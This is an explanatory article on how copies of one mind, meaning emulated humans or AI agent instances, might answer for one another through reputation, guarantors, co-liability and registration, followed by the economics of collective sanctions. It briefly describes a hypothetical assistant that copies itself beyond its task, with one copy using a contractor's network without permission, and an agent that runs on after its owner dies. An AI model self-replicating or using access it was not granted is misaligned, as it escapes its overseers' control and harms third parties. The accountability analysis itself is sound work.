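# Collective reputation, mutual vouching and shared liability among copies of one mind

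## What is a copy clan, and what would it mean for its members to answer for one another?

A copy clan is all the minds copied from one original mind, including copies of copies. No clan of copied human minds exists. The idea comes from writing about brain emulation, the hypothetical technique of running a particular person's brain as software, and from the question of how a society would deal with many copies of one person. For example, if one copy cheats a customer, the customer might try to collect from the others, the others might have promised in advance to pay, or the public might stop trusting all of them.

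People have long lived under such arrangements. In some societies without a state, kin groups paid for killings by their members. Medieval English law put villagers into small groups that answered for one another, and some poor borrowers today guarantee each other's loans. A group of copies would resemble these groups, but differ chiefly because its members start out with the same memories and character.

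### Copying a mind

Copying a mind makes a second mind with the same memories and dispositions. The copying point is the moment when one mind becomes two or more. The copies share a single history up to that point, but afterward each has its own experiences and does not remember what happens to the others.

Suppose someone copies a bookkeeper at noon on a Monday. Both copies remember the same childhood and the same breakfast, know the same passwords, and have the same plans. If one of them quarrels with a client on Tuesday, the other won't know unless someone tells them. Identical twins are the closest everyday comparison, but they don't remember having been one person.

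The economist Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes copying in much the same way, with copies sharing memories and mental habits before their experiences diverge. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, focuses more on motives. Copies begin with identical loyalties, but experience may make their loyalties diverge, and he suggests that a group determined to stay united might agree to delete each copy after a short time and start a new one from the same saved state.

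Saved states complicate the definition slightly. Hanson thinks emulated minds could afford to store an archive copy of themselves about every five minutes. A copy started from an archive remembers only what happened before the archive was saved, so a copy restarted from a three-year-old file diverged from the original three years ago, not on the day of the restart. Philosophers disagree about whether any copy is the same person as the original, but for questions of liability it is enough, to begin with, that copies act separately.

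### Brain emulations and software agents

Most of the literature on copied minds is about brain emulations, or ems, which are software minds made by modelling a particular human brain in detail. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but a diary holds far less information than a brain, so when someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. If the original was honest in situations that nobody wrote down, only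 an emulation gives much reason to expect the same honesty from the copy.

Nobody is close to emulating a person. Zanichelli and colleagues place both mouse and human emulation at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. In September 2026, Google and its partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

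In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 Russian article in Троицкий вариант — Наука, tempers that claim. In the 2024 fly-brain model it covers, only the wiring and the number of contacts between cells came from the brain map. The modellers took everything else from another model's predictions or set it to one value for the whole brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* forecasts that a human brain will probably run on a computer within a few decades, but not within a few years.

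Software agents, the case that exists today, are programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer trains one model and runs many instances of it at once, and an instance can start others. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite Kimi K2.5, whose maker advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. The paper opens with an invented case set in 2030, in which a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and brings in other companies' agents to help. Three months later federal investigators arrive because an agent in the swarm had used a defence contractor's network without permission, and nobody can work out which one.

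An em has one human ancestor and remembers that person's life, so it is easy to say when it was copied. With software agents, what counts as a clan depends on what somebody copied. Arbel and colleagues list three options: the weights alone (the numbers, fixed in training, that hold what the model has learned), the weights together with the standing instructions a company gives the model, or the whole conversation so far. Two instances that share a long conversation are fairly close to the em case, while two that share only weights have no common past to remember, although they may well have the same faults. The philosopher Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory, not to the model or the machine. On that view, a single model supports a great many entities.

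Sharing weights does not guarantee the same behaviour, either. The online essay *different senses in which two ais can be the same* describes a model that is trained one way to write code and another way to criticise it, and that can tell which job it is doing. Such a model may behave like two different agents. Being a copy is therefore a matter of degree for software, but not for a freshly made em.

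Ems and chatbots also differ in their control over copying. Hanson allows for ems who can veto copies of themselves. A chatbot has no such veto, and its user can often roll a conversation back and try again. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on AI identity, gives this rollback as a reason why an AI cannot bargain as a human can. An opponent learns from each refusal and uses the lesson on an earlier version of the AI that has no memory of the exchange.

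The ems in Hanson's book earn wages and have legal liabilities. However, O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break the law. An AI agent also owns nothing with which to pay a victim. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by humans, partly so that courts would have assets to reach.

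### A family tree of copies

Nora is a bookkeeper. A clinic scans her brain, and the scan destroys it, as Hanson expects of the first scans. The clinic starts two ems from the scan, called East and West because they take jobs in different cities. After a year at work, each splits into two.

- **Nora**, the original
  - **East**
    - **East-1**
    - **East-2**, who commits the fraud
  - **West**
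    - **West-1**
    - **West-2**

Nora's copies together make up her copy clan, or lineage. A branch is the part of a clan that descends from one later copying point, so East-1 and East-2 form the East branch, and West-1 and West-2 the West branch. Copies in the same branch share more history. East-1 and East-2 both remember Nora's life up to the scan and East's year at work, whereas East-2 and West-1 share only Nora's life up to the scan. When East splits, one might ask which of the two copies is really East, a puzzle Arbel and colleagues also raise about AI agents that branch. Giving both copies new names avoids the question.

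Six months after the split, East-2 forges invoices and takes $100,000 from a client, a shipping firm. East-2 first thought of the fraud after parting from East-1, and none of the others knew. East-2 has spent or hidden most of the money, and a court can find only $10,000 in East-2's name. The other three copies each have $60,000 in savings.

### Four ways of answering for a copy

Hanson expects clans to be units of liability, among other things. That could mean several arrangements, which differ in who sets them up and who ends up paying the shipping firm.

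*Collective reputation* is what outsiders expect of a member because of what other members have done. It doesn't require a promise or a court. When news of the fraud spreads, West-1's customers ask for larger deposits and a bank decides against hiring East-1 to handle cash. The shipping firm gets $10,000 from East-2 and loses the other $90,000. The innocent copies may lose a good deal of income, but the firm receives none of it. Restaurant chains face the same problem when one kitchen makes its guests ill and bookings fall at all the others.

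*Vouching* is a promise to a third party to pay, or to suffer some other loss, if the person vouched for does wrong. Parents vouch when they co-sign a student's lease. Suppose East-1 had guaranteed East-2's honesty to the shipping firm up to $50,000. The firm would collect $10,000 from East-2 and $50,000 from East-1, leaving it $40,000 short. West-1 and West-2 would owe nothing because they made no promise. The guarantee would also have been useful to the firm before the fraud, because it showed that a copy with East-2's memories was willing to risk $50,000 on East-2's honesty.

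Under *mutual insurance* the members agree among themselves to share losses, as farmers do when they pool money against barn fires. Suppose each of the four copies paid $25,000 into a common fund at the start to cover harm done by any of them. The fund pays the firm the full $100,000, so each copy, including East-2, bears a quarter of the loss. The firm need not have known about the fund. Ordinary liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongs, so the copies would have had to decide to cover fraud, and they would presumably try to recover the money from East-2 afterwards.

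*Shared liability* is a rule that makes members of a group answer for a wrong done by one of them, whether or not they agreed to it. In Nora's clan, the court takes $10,000 from East-2 and then $30,000 from each of the other three. Arbel and colleagues mention a similar Brazilian paternity case, in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, neither would admit it, and the court ordered both to pay child support. The Brazilian court held both twins liable because it did not know who was responsible, whereas the court in Nora's case goes to the other members because the known culprit cannot pay in full. A legal system could accept one of these grounds and reject the other.

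A penalty is a *collective sanction* when members who did nothing wrong have to bear it. The term also covers penalties that bring the victim no money, such as cancelling the bookkeeping licence of every copy of Nora.

### Deterrence and insurance

Economists usually measure a penalty's deterrent force as its size multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If a parking fine is $60 and wardens catch one driver in ten, not paying the meter costs $6 on average, so a driver who owes $8 saves $2 on average by not paying. The city can raise the fine or hire more wardens, and in this simple model doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught. The penalty deters if *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the probability of punishment, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from the wrong. East-2 gained $100,000, so with an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have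 had to be more than $200,000 to deter it.

A penalty also deters only if the wrongdoer cares about the loss. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's wrongs, and the law must punish both to deter either. Likewise, a $30,000 bill for West-1 deters East-2 only to the extent that East-2 cares about West-1's losses.

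A wrongdoer who is too poor to pay for the harm is *judgment-proof*. An uninsured driver with no savings who wrecks a $40,000 car owes $40,000 but will pay almost nothing, and knows this while driving. The penalty in the formula is therefore the fine or everything the wrongdoer has, whichever is less. East-2 had $10,000 within reach of a court, so at even odds the expected penalty was $5,000, against a gain of $100,000.

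If Hanson is right about the em economy, a great many copies would be in this position. He expects competition to push wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware an em runs on, which would leave ems little to save. He also expects most ems to be temporary copies that end after a short task. Prison can punish people who have no money, but nobody can fine or imprison a copy that no longer exists.

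*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the loss. A driver with full insurance on a rental car may park it where they would never park their own. Nora's copies face the same temptation once the common fund exists, because a copy that causes a loss bears only a quarter of it. The rest of the clan bears the other three quarters, which gives the copies a reason to watch and restrain one another. This is *mutual monitoring*, and much of the case for making groups answer for their members depends on whether it happens.

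*Adverse selection* arises before anyone signs a contract. People who know they are bad risks are the most eager to buy insurance, and a seller who cannot identify them has to charge everyone the same. A dental plan with a single price attracts people who already have toothache. The price goes up to pay for their treatment, some people with good teeth leave, and the price goes up again. Copies have an unusual advantage, because at the moment of copying neither knows anything about itself that the other does not. East-2 could not have hidden a bad character from East-1 on the day they parted, but by the time of the fraud, East-1's knowledge was six months out of date.

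## What has been proposed for holding groups of copies to account?

Hanson has come closest to describing a society in which copies answer for one another. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), he presents this as a forecast, not a recommendation. He has also proposed a reform of human criminal law that would require everyone to have a guarantor, and a copy clan could adopt it with few changes. Researchers at Google DeepMind have sketched ways of registering and punishing software agents, including one in which an agent's bad reputation passes to the agents it creates.

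### Clans in *The Age of Em*

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families, or even an identical twin, so he concludes that clans would act as single units when raising money, bearing legal liability, taking part in politics, negotiating wages and buying goods. In the book's *Introduction* he adds that clans would regulate their members' behaviour to protect the clan's reputation, and he thinks this would make ems fairly trustworthy. In Nora's case, the shipping firm would send its bill to the clan. Knowing this could happen, the clan might have forbidden any copy to handle a client's money alone.

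Reputation would matter so much because there would be few names to remember. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John". An employer who had worked with many Johns would know roughly what to expect from the next, and a dishonest John could lose the others work. Clans might also buy stakes in the firms that employ their members, giving them another reason to stop members from cheating those firms. To preserve unity, they would avoid having members argue or compete with one another.

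Trust inside a clan explains why a copy would accept the clan's rules and share its costs, but it doesn't make the clan pay outsiders. For that, a court has to hold the clan liable and the clan has to have money. Money is a problem if most ems earn barely enough to run, though the clan might get it from its stakes in firms.

Courts would at least have less trouble finding the guilty copy. In *Rules*, the book's chapter on law, Hanson suggests that a court could consult an archived copy from just before a crime to learn what the em knew and intended. It could, for example, wake and question an archive of East-2 from the morning of the first forgery. A police copy working in isolation could also search private records, report only whether it had found a violation, and then end. If these methods worked, courts would rarely face the problem the Brazilian court had with the twins, and would turn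 to the whole clan mainly when the guilty copy could not pay.

Hanson also expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem for ems than family nepotism is for us, and he thinks ems would need strong policies to suppress it. For example, an expert giving advice might favour a member of the same clan. The law would also need protection, because clans could form stronger political coalitions than families can. He thinks some existing rules of evidence already protect the law in this way, including limits on statistical inferences about members of groups. Under such a rule, a court could not treat East-2's fraud as evidence against East-1, even if their customers did.

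His essay *Beware Extended Family* discusses human clans. Northern Europe, where clans weakened early, developed larger and stronger firms, cities and nations, and is richer today. People with strong families are happier and healthier, other things being equal, but he associates strong clans with less trust, fairness and rule of law in society at large. A comparison between regions can't prove that weak clans caused the wealth. Still, the problem could clearly arise in a copy clan. If East-1 will lose $30,000 when East-2's fraud comes to light, it has a reason to prevent the fraud beforehand and to help conceal it afterwards.

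### A guarantor for everyone

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson argues that ancient societies controlled crime through torture, slavery, and the liability and reputation of clans. Modern societies have less stomach for such things, as well as weaker clans and stronger governments, so they use police and prisons. He thinks this leaves the public with corrupt police who protect one another, and proposes a competitive system instead. He wrote it for humans. As he sets it out in that essay and in the shorter *Who Vouches For You?*, it works like this:

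1. The state decides, as it does now, which acts are crimes, and courts decide whether a particular accusation is true. For each crime, the state sets a fine and a bounty.
2. Everyone must have a guarantor (Hanson's word is "voucher"), an insurer rich enough to pay the client's fines. He suggests cover of at least a few million dollars.
3. The client and the guarantor agree on a contract. Clients can lower their premium by accepting harsher punishment, such as prison or exile, or by giving up some freedom or privacy, for example by wearing an ankle bracelet or letting the guarantor read their emails. They can also accept co-liability with friends, so that the guarantor punishes all of them if a court convicts any one.
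4. When someone commits a crime, private bounty hunters collect evidence and sue. A hunter who convinces the court earns the bounty.
5. The guilty client pays the fine. If the client doesn't, the guarantor pays it and then punishes the client as the contract allows.

The nearest familiar case is compulsory car insurance, but Hanson's guarantor would have much more power over the client. In *Violent Offense Under Bounties & Vouchers* he reasons that the guarantor has the strongest interest in stopping a client who is about to hurt someone, because it must pay for the damage, so contracts would nearly always let it use force. People without a guarantor would face severe punishment. He also suggests a quick auction in which nearby guarantors compete to take on such a person for the lowest price and deliver them to a public detention centre, where they would stay until they found a guarantor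 of their own.

Clients could change guarantors whenever they liked, but co-liable friends would have to switch together. Otherwise, anyone who suspected a friend could leave just before the friend was arrested. A former guarantor might also have to pay for crimes the client had planned while under its cover.

A clan could use the scheme by signing a co-liability clause. Suppose the fine for a fraud like East-2's is $250,000, and each of the four copies has a 1 per cent chance per year of being convicted of one. As before, the guarantor can collect only $10,000 from the culprit, and the other three copies have savings of $60,000 each. Without co-liability, the guarantor loses $240,000 on each fraud, so it must charge each copy at least $2,400 a year. If the clause makes the other copies forfeit their savings, the guarantor collects $180,000 from them, loses only $60,000 on each fraud, and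 can charge each copy as little as $600 a year.

Under co-liability, each copy would lose $60,000 if any of the other three committed a fraud. That would cost it $1,800 a year on average, exactly what it saves on the premium. Co-liability therefore saves the copies money only if it makes fraud rarer, or if their willingness to sign persuades the guarantor that they are safer than it had assumed. If they watched one another and halved the risk of fraud to 0.5 per cent, each would pay a premium of $300 and expect to lose $900 because of the others. The total of $1,200 is half the original premium, though the copies would also spend some time watching.

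Copying would require some new rules. Hanson wants parents to find guarantors for their children, and the equivalent rule would require whoever orders a copy to arrange its cover before it runs. His rule on earlier plans would have an odd effect if Nora had planned a fraud before her scan. East and West would both have woken up with the plan, and Nora's guarantor might owe a fine for each of them.

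### Objections to the guarantor scheme

Readers of Hanson's blog objected that guarantors would gain by hiding evidence, because a guarantor loses money when a court convicts its client. If bounty hunters could force it to hand over the client's emails, it would do best not to read them, or to delete them promptly, as companies already do with old documents. It would also have no reason to charge more for privacy, since a client with more privacy is harder to convict.

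In the lecture slides *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson proposes making the fine depend on the client's privacy. If *H* is the amount a criminal should expect to pay and *p* is the chance of being caught, the fine is *H*/*p*, so the expected fine is *H* at every level of privacy. With *H* at $125,000, a client with an even chance of being caught faces a fine of $250,000, and a client whose privacy cuts the chance to one in four faces $500,000. The guarantor expects to pay $125,000 for either client, so it gains nothing from the extra privacy.

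*p* is hard to measure because nobody knows how many crimes go undetected. Hanson proposes that everyone keep private records for about ten years and choose one of perhaps four levels of privacy and freedom. Every so often, a lottery would pick one of about a hundred regions and force everyone there to the lowest level. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, would estimate each region's crime rate if the lottery picked it and if it did not. Opening the records should expose hidden crimes, so the ratio of the first estimate to the second would be roughly 1/*p*.

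This removes the general advantage of privacy. However, the adjustment is an average for each region and level, so a guarantor that secretly destroys more evidence than its competitors still gains an advantage. Missing records would also make hidden crime look rarer than it is. The answer therefore depends on enforcing the duty to keep records, and a copy clan might be especially good at evading that duty because, for example, East-1 knows any password that East-2 has not changed since they parted.

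Bounty hunters could cheat as well. If the fine is $250,000 and the bounty is $50,000, a hunter with proof of the crime could offer to keep quiet if the guarantor paid $150,000, and both would be better off. Hanson would limit such deals by setting the bounty close to the fine. Other readers feared long, one-sided contracts that nobody reads, and asked how a client could sue a guarantor with the power to lock the client up. The slides allow for regulation of what clients may agree to, but that would restore some of the uniform rules Hanson wants to replace.

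The strongest moral objection is that poor people with high premiums would have to sell rights, such as privacy or freedom of movement, that richer people could keep. One reader argued that people have a right not to be enslaved for failing to pay an insurance premium, and that describing help for them as pity is not neutral.

Hanson suggests that fines could rise with wealth, so that the rich could not buy their way out of the law, and that the state could subsidise premiums or offer its own cover. Some poor ex-convicts might still have to work at isolated mining or logging camps, but he points out that today they might be in prison. He also notes that poor drivers with many accidents get no special cheap insurance. These comparisons are somewhat persuasive for people with convictions, but much less so for a poor person who has never broken the law and who today keeps their emails private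 without paying a premium. Poor, law-abiding people would be typical among ems. If wages fall as far as Hanson expects, most copies would have little to offer a guarantor except their privacy, their freedom and their liability for one another.

### Registering software agents

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI agents that run for a long time and remember past dealings. Its hardest case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so a court could punish an agent without first deciding whether it is conscious. Similarly, under maritime law, a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach.

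For an agent, the asset to seize would be its registration, meaning its right to do business. The algorithmic corporation, an AI-run company proposed by Arbel and colleagues, would serve the same purpose. A register does little good if a punished agent can clone itself and sign up under a new name, so Leibo and colleagues sketch two designs meant to prevent this. In both, the companies that supply the underlying language models would act as gatekeepers and check agents' credentials. They assume that those companies are themselves accountable.

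The *individualist* design treats each agent as a separate unit with a permanent identity. A registrar verifies the human operator, if there is one, inspects the agent's code, and may require a deposit. If the agent commits a serious wrong, the authorities revoke its registration, keep any deposit, and pursue the operator if they can find one. Other agents must refuse to deal with the culprit or risk punishment. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. Similar agents that did no harm are unaffected. If Nora's copies were registered this way, only East-2 would lose the right to work.

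The *relational* design, loosely inspired by Confucian ethics, identifies an agent by who made it, who supervises it, and which peers and organisation it works with. An agent needs several approvals to register, including one from a supervisor who accepts a duty to monitor it. If the agent does wrong, the authorities ask which of these relationships failed. The agent faces the heaviest penalty. Its supervisor may lose some capacity or come under extra monitoring, and its peers may go on probation if they neglected a duty to watch one another. Future agents from the same lineage face more scrutiny, and the organisation may lose reputation.

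New agents also inherit the reputation of their makers. To get a fresh start, an agent from a disgraced lineage would need another lineage and organisation to take it in, and both would risk collective punishment if it did harm. They would therefore have much the same reason for caution as Hanson's guarantor.

The relational design puts peers on probation because they failed in a duty, but it puts newly made agents under scrutiny because of who made them. If East-1 had accepted a duty to check East-2's books and ignored it, probation would penalize East-1's own neglect. A new copy made from East-1 next year would face scrutiny without having neglected anything. The design also leaves open how far up the family tree a registrar should look. If the registrar stops at East, the West branch escapes, and if the registrar goes back to Nora, every copy is under suspicion. Leibo and colleagues tested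 neither design, and they say that others are possible.

### What the proposals assume about copies

- Hanson's clans have to stay loyal after their members have spent years apart. Shulman's superorganisms, groups that delete and restart their copies to keep them united, would not leave this to chance. A clan also has to notice what its members are doing, and hold enough money to pay when it fails to stop them.
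- The guarantor scheme, with a co-liability clause, saves a clan money only if copies restrain one another or if signing reveals something about their character. The premium of $600 also assumes that frauds happen one at a time. If the temptation was already there at the copying point, several copies might give in to it in the same year, and the guarantor would find fewer innocent copies with savings to collect.
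- Individualist registration works best when the fault belongs to one agent. If East-2's dishonesty came from Nora, revoking East-2's registration leaves three more copies with the same weakness at work.
- Relational registration relies on one agent's conduct being informative about others in its lineage, and on registrars being able to trace that lineage. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copying. For software, Leibo and colleagues mention blockchain systems that permanently record which agent created which. But such a record follows creation, so two agents that different makers built on the same model would count as unrelated, even if they shared all of the model's faults.

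## When does punishing a group deter more than punishing the culprit?

Copies held liable for one another's wrongs have a reason to restrain one another, and most proposals for copy clans assume that they would. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson studied the same assumption in human groups in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). He argued that punishing a whole group can deter more than punishing the culprit when the members are better able than the state to find and control him. They may notice that he has money he can't explain, and they can refuse to work with him. Chapkovski and Han's *Strike one hundred to educate one* (2021) quotes Levinson's reason for punishing innocent members, which is that they may be "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control" the culprit. A teacher who keeps the whole class after school because of one prankster relies on the same idea.

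Suppose ten people own $200 each, and one of them can gain $100 by an act that does $300 of harm. If the state goes after only the culprit, it catches him 10 per cent of the time and takes his $200. Investigators can trace the act to the group 40 per cent of the time, though they can't tell which member did it. If the state punishes the group, it takes everything from all ten.

| Rule | Chance of punishment | Culprit expects to lose | Other nine expect to lose |
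|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the culprit | 10% | $20 | $0 |
| Punish the group | 40% | $80 | $720 |

Neither rule deters the culprit, because his expected loss under each is less than $100. But under the second rule the other nine will spend up to $720 to stop him, and stopping him shouldn't be hard, since he expects a net gain of only $20. They could threaten to throw him out or pay him $21 to drop the idea, though other members might then threaten crimes to get paid.

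Group punishment is worth considering here only because the state rarely catches the culprit and he has little to lose. Punishing him alone would be enough to deter him if the state caught him more than half the time or if he owned more than $1,000.

If the culprit cares even 3 per cent as much about the others' losses as about his own, their $720 adds about $22 to his expected loss of $80, and the act is no longer profitable. Levinson thought that in a close enough group it makes no difference whether the state spreads a penalty evenly or puts all of it on one member chosen at random. Roman commanders used random punishment when they executed one soldier in ten to keep discipline.

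Ancient Athens seems to have relied more on frightening offenders than on getting their associates to restrain them. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* (Lanni 2017) finds that the city seldom punished groups, and that when it did, it mostly aimed to deter wrongdoers directly. Only the penalties on boards of magistrates fit the theory that collective punishment works by making members police one another.

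With a 50% chance of discovery, the three innocent copies in Nora's clan faced a combined expected loss of $45,000. That amount would have paid for a thorough audit of East-2's books, but they had no reason to order one.

### Who does the policing

Even a group that would gain from policing may not do it. Each of the nine innocent members has $80 at stake. If stopping the culprit costs $200, no member will pay for it alone, although splitting the bill would cost each of them only about $22. The larger the group, the easier it is to leave the job to somebody else. *Collective Responsibility* (Miceli, 2013) cites the economists Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci, who suggest that this helps explain why societies moved towards individual responsibility as their communities grew.

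Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, model a group that enforces its rule partly by punishing members who fail to punish. The members stand in a circle, and each checks whether the neighbour on one side has followed the rule. There may then be another round, in which each checks whether that neighbour did the checking, and so on for an unknown number of rounds. A member who gets a bad report is penalised.

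The threat of a penalty can keep members checking if checks are cheap and a skipped check is likely to be noticed. Suppose a penalty costs its target $100 and a check costs the checker $10. A member who skips a check gets a bad report 60 per cent of the time, while a diligent member gets one by mistake 10 per cent of the time. Skipping therefore raises the risk of a penalty by 50 percentage points, which costs $50 on average if another round is certain to follow. Since a check costs only $10, a one-in-five chance of another round is enough to keep everybody checking.

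Levine and Modica apply the model to groups whose members contribute to a shared benefit. If the benefit per person is small, only small groups contribute, with or without peer discipline. Groups of any size contribute fully if the benefit is large and they can discipline their members. How easily members can check on one another therefore matters more than group size alone. Discipline is a burden even when everyone behaves, because members must keep checking on one another and some are penalized by mistake.

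### Expelling people who are probably harmless

A group facing a heavy penalty may control its members too much. Suppose that one of the ten has a 1 per cent chance of committing the act this year. He costs the other nine an expected $7.20 (1 per cent of $720), while the expected harm to society is $3 (1 per cent of $300). If his membership is worth $5 a year, the others gain $2.20 by expelling him, but society gives up $5 of value to avoid at most $3 of harm. This over-exclusion may not even prevent the harm, because he can commit the same act as an outsider, and the others would no longer be liable for it.

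This happens in the example because the state takes too much. It takes $2,000 from the group 40 per cent of the time, an average of $800 for an act that does $300 of harm. If it took only $75 from each member, the average would be $300. The other nine would then expect to lose $270 if the act took place, so a member with a 1 per cent chance of offending would cost them $2.70 on average, and they would keep him. They would also have less reason to stop a real plan, though their expected loss of $270 would still be well above the $70 the culprit would expect to gain.

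A group fined in proportion to the harm may still expel a member whose value exceeds the risk he brings, because the others count only the part of his value that reaches them. If he produces $5 of value and keeps $3, the others receive $2 and will expel him over a risk of $2.70. He could offer to pay them the difference. This amounts to insurance, and Miceli notes that when members pay premiums in proportion to the risk they bring, nobody bears an undeserved punishment. But the group has to know each member's risk, and the member has to be able to pay.

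Besides expelling people, the nine could control them excessively by reading everyone's letters or forbidding anyone to travel alone. They might accept a lot of lost freedom to avoid losing $720. In one of Shulman's superorganisms, a copy with a 1 per cent chance of offending might face deletion.

### When the group takes the wrongdoer's side

The nine members in the example have nothing to gain from the crime. Suppose instead that all ten plan a larger theft that will bring each $100, with the same 40 per cent chance that the state takes everything. Each expects to gain $100 and lose $80, so nobody has a reason to object. A group with a shared criminal aim will use its knowledge and discipline to help commit the crime, and may turn on any member who wants to stop it.

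Innocent members may also find it easier to fight the authority than to fight the culprit. In a 1990 model, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn found that collective sanctions can lead a group to enforce compliance on its members or to resist the authority together, depending on how burdensome each is. In the example, the nine will spend up to $720 to prevent the act, and up to $720 afterwards to keep investigators from tracing it. Destroying a ledger usually costs less than supervising ten people. Miceli notes a similar worry that group penalties for street gangs may encourage an "us versus them" attitude and discourage people from helping the police.

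Monitoring can hurt a group by producing evidence against it. Suppose the ten could install cameras that would stop half of all attempts but let investigators trace the other half to the group 90 per cent of the time. The nine innocent members own $1,800 between them. With cameras they expect to lose $810 per attempt (half of 90 per cent of $1,800), compared with $720 without, so they won't install cameras even if they are free. Miceli reports that the legal economist Jennifer Arlen made this point about companies that are liable for their employees' crimes.

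Dillbary (2021), in *The Case Against Collective Liability*, extends the criticism to civil cases, such as those where courts hold a whole surgical team liable for a sponge left inside a patient. He argues that collective liability can weaken people's reasons to take care and to watch one another, and can reward those who know the culprit for keeping quiet, lying or conspiring to lie. His examples also include evicting whole families from public housing because one person was involved with drugs. Under such a rule, a mother who reports her son's drug dealing may lose her home.

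Suppose one of five people in an operating theatre causes $500 of harm. If the court knows who did it, that person pays the whole $500, and otherwise each of the five pays $100. Someone who could prevent the harm by taking $200 worth of extra trouble would do so if they expected to pay $500, but not if they expected to pay $100. Once the harm has happened, the culprit saves $400 by staying hidden, while a colleague who saw it loses $100 by saying nothing. If the culprit pays the colleague between $100 and $400 to keep quiet, both are better off at the expense of the other three. The two could also agree to blame a third person, and then neither would pay any damages.

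If all four colleagues know, the culprit can't profitably buy their silence, because together they lose $400 by keeping quiet, which is as much as he saves. The danger of such a bargain is greatest when only a few members know, which is also when the court most needs a witness.

A much larger penalty would encourage the culprit to confess. If the court threatens to take $600 from each of the five unless it learns who did it, the culprit would rather confess and pay $500. Miceli attributes this idea to the law professor Saul Levmore, who was discussing *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 case in which a California court let a patient injured during an operation claim jointly from several of the people who had treated him. Levmore saw that the threat might not work, because a culprit may doubt that any court would take $3,000 from five people for $500 of harm.

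Dillbary proposes a remedy that would avoid the need to identify the culprit, which he thinks could work in cases ranging from malpractice to assault and larceny. If nobody's liability depended on who did it, nobody would gain by lying about it. However, a court that doesn't find out who the culprit is loses one of the main pieces of information group liability should reveal.

### How many people should the state punish?

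In 1999 someone raped a student in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and DNA evidence pointed to a pair of identical twins. Both denied it, and both remained free. In January 2017 police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists and medical observers, during protests at President Trump's inauguration, and prosecutors tried to hold dozens of them responsible for windows that a handful had smashed. By 2018, after several acquittals and mistrials, prosecutors had dropped the remaining charges. In *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), Dillbary and Miceli use the two cases to argue that punishing innocent people is often a choice rather than a mistake. When the offender is one of several suspects, the state has to decide how many to punish.

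Miceli gives the simplest version of the problem, in which the state punishes either one suspect or everyone. The offender belongs to a group of *n* people. Society gains *B* if the offender suffers punishment and loses *k* for every innocent person who does. Under individual punishment, the state spends *c* on detection and picks the right person with probability *p*. The net benefits are:

- individual punishment: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*k* − *c*
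- group punishment: *B* − (*n* − 1)*k*

Group punishment always reaches the culprit and avoids the cost of detection, but it also punishes *n* − 1 innocent people. Suppose *B* is $300, *n* is ten, and spending $50 on detection gives an even chance of finding the culprit. Group punishment is then better only if *k* is below about $24. If society doesn't mind punishing the innocent, group punishment is always better, and Miceli concludes that the main justification for individual punishment is a dislike of wrongful punishment.

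The result changes a good deal if the group might hand over the culprit. With an 80 per cent chance that it will, the state expects to punish 1.8 innocent people instead of nine, and group punishment is better as long as *k* is below about $154. Miceli thinks culprits can hide more easily in a large group, while members of a small group are too loyal to betray one another. He therefore expects the threat to work best on groups of moderate size that don't last long. By that reasoning, a copy clan that stays together for years would be a poor candidate.

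This model builds on *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (2007), in which Miceli and Segerson treat retribution and deterrence as separate goals. They find that individual punishment is always better for deterrence, but that group punishment may be better for retribution when detection works badly.

Dillbary and Miceli reach a different conclusion partly because they let the state choose the size of the punished group. Miceli and Segerson took that size as given. In the newer model, the state also chooses how much to spend on detection and how severe the penalty should be. One of the examples concerns 200 protesters, one of whom does $500 of damage. The state can fine randomly chosen protesters and give each the same expected fine, whatever the number it picks:

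| Protesters fined | Fine for each | Chance that a given protester pays | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $500 | 100% | $500 |
| 50 | $2,000 | 25% | $500 |
| 1 | $100,000 | 0.5% | $500 |

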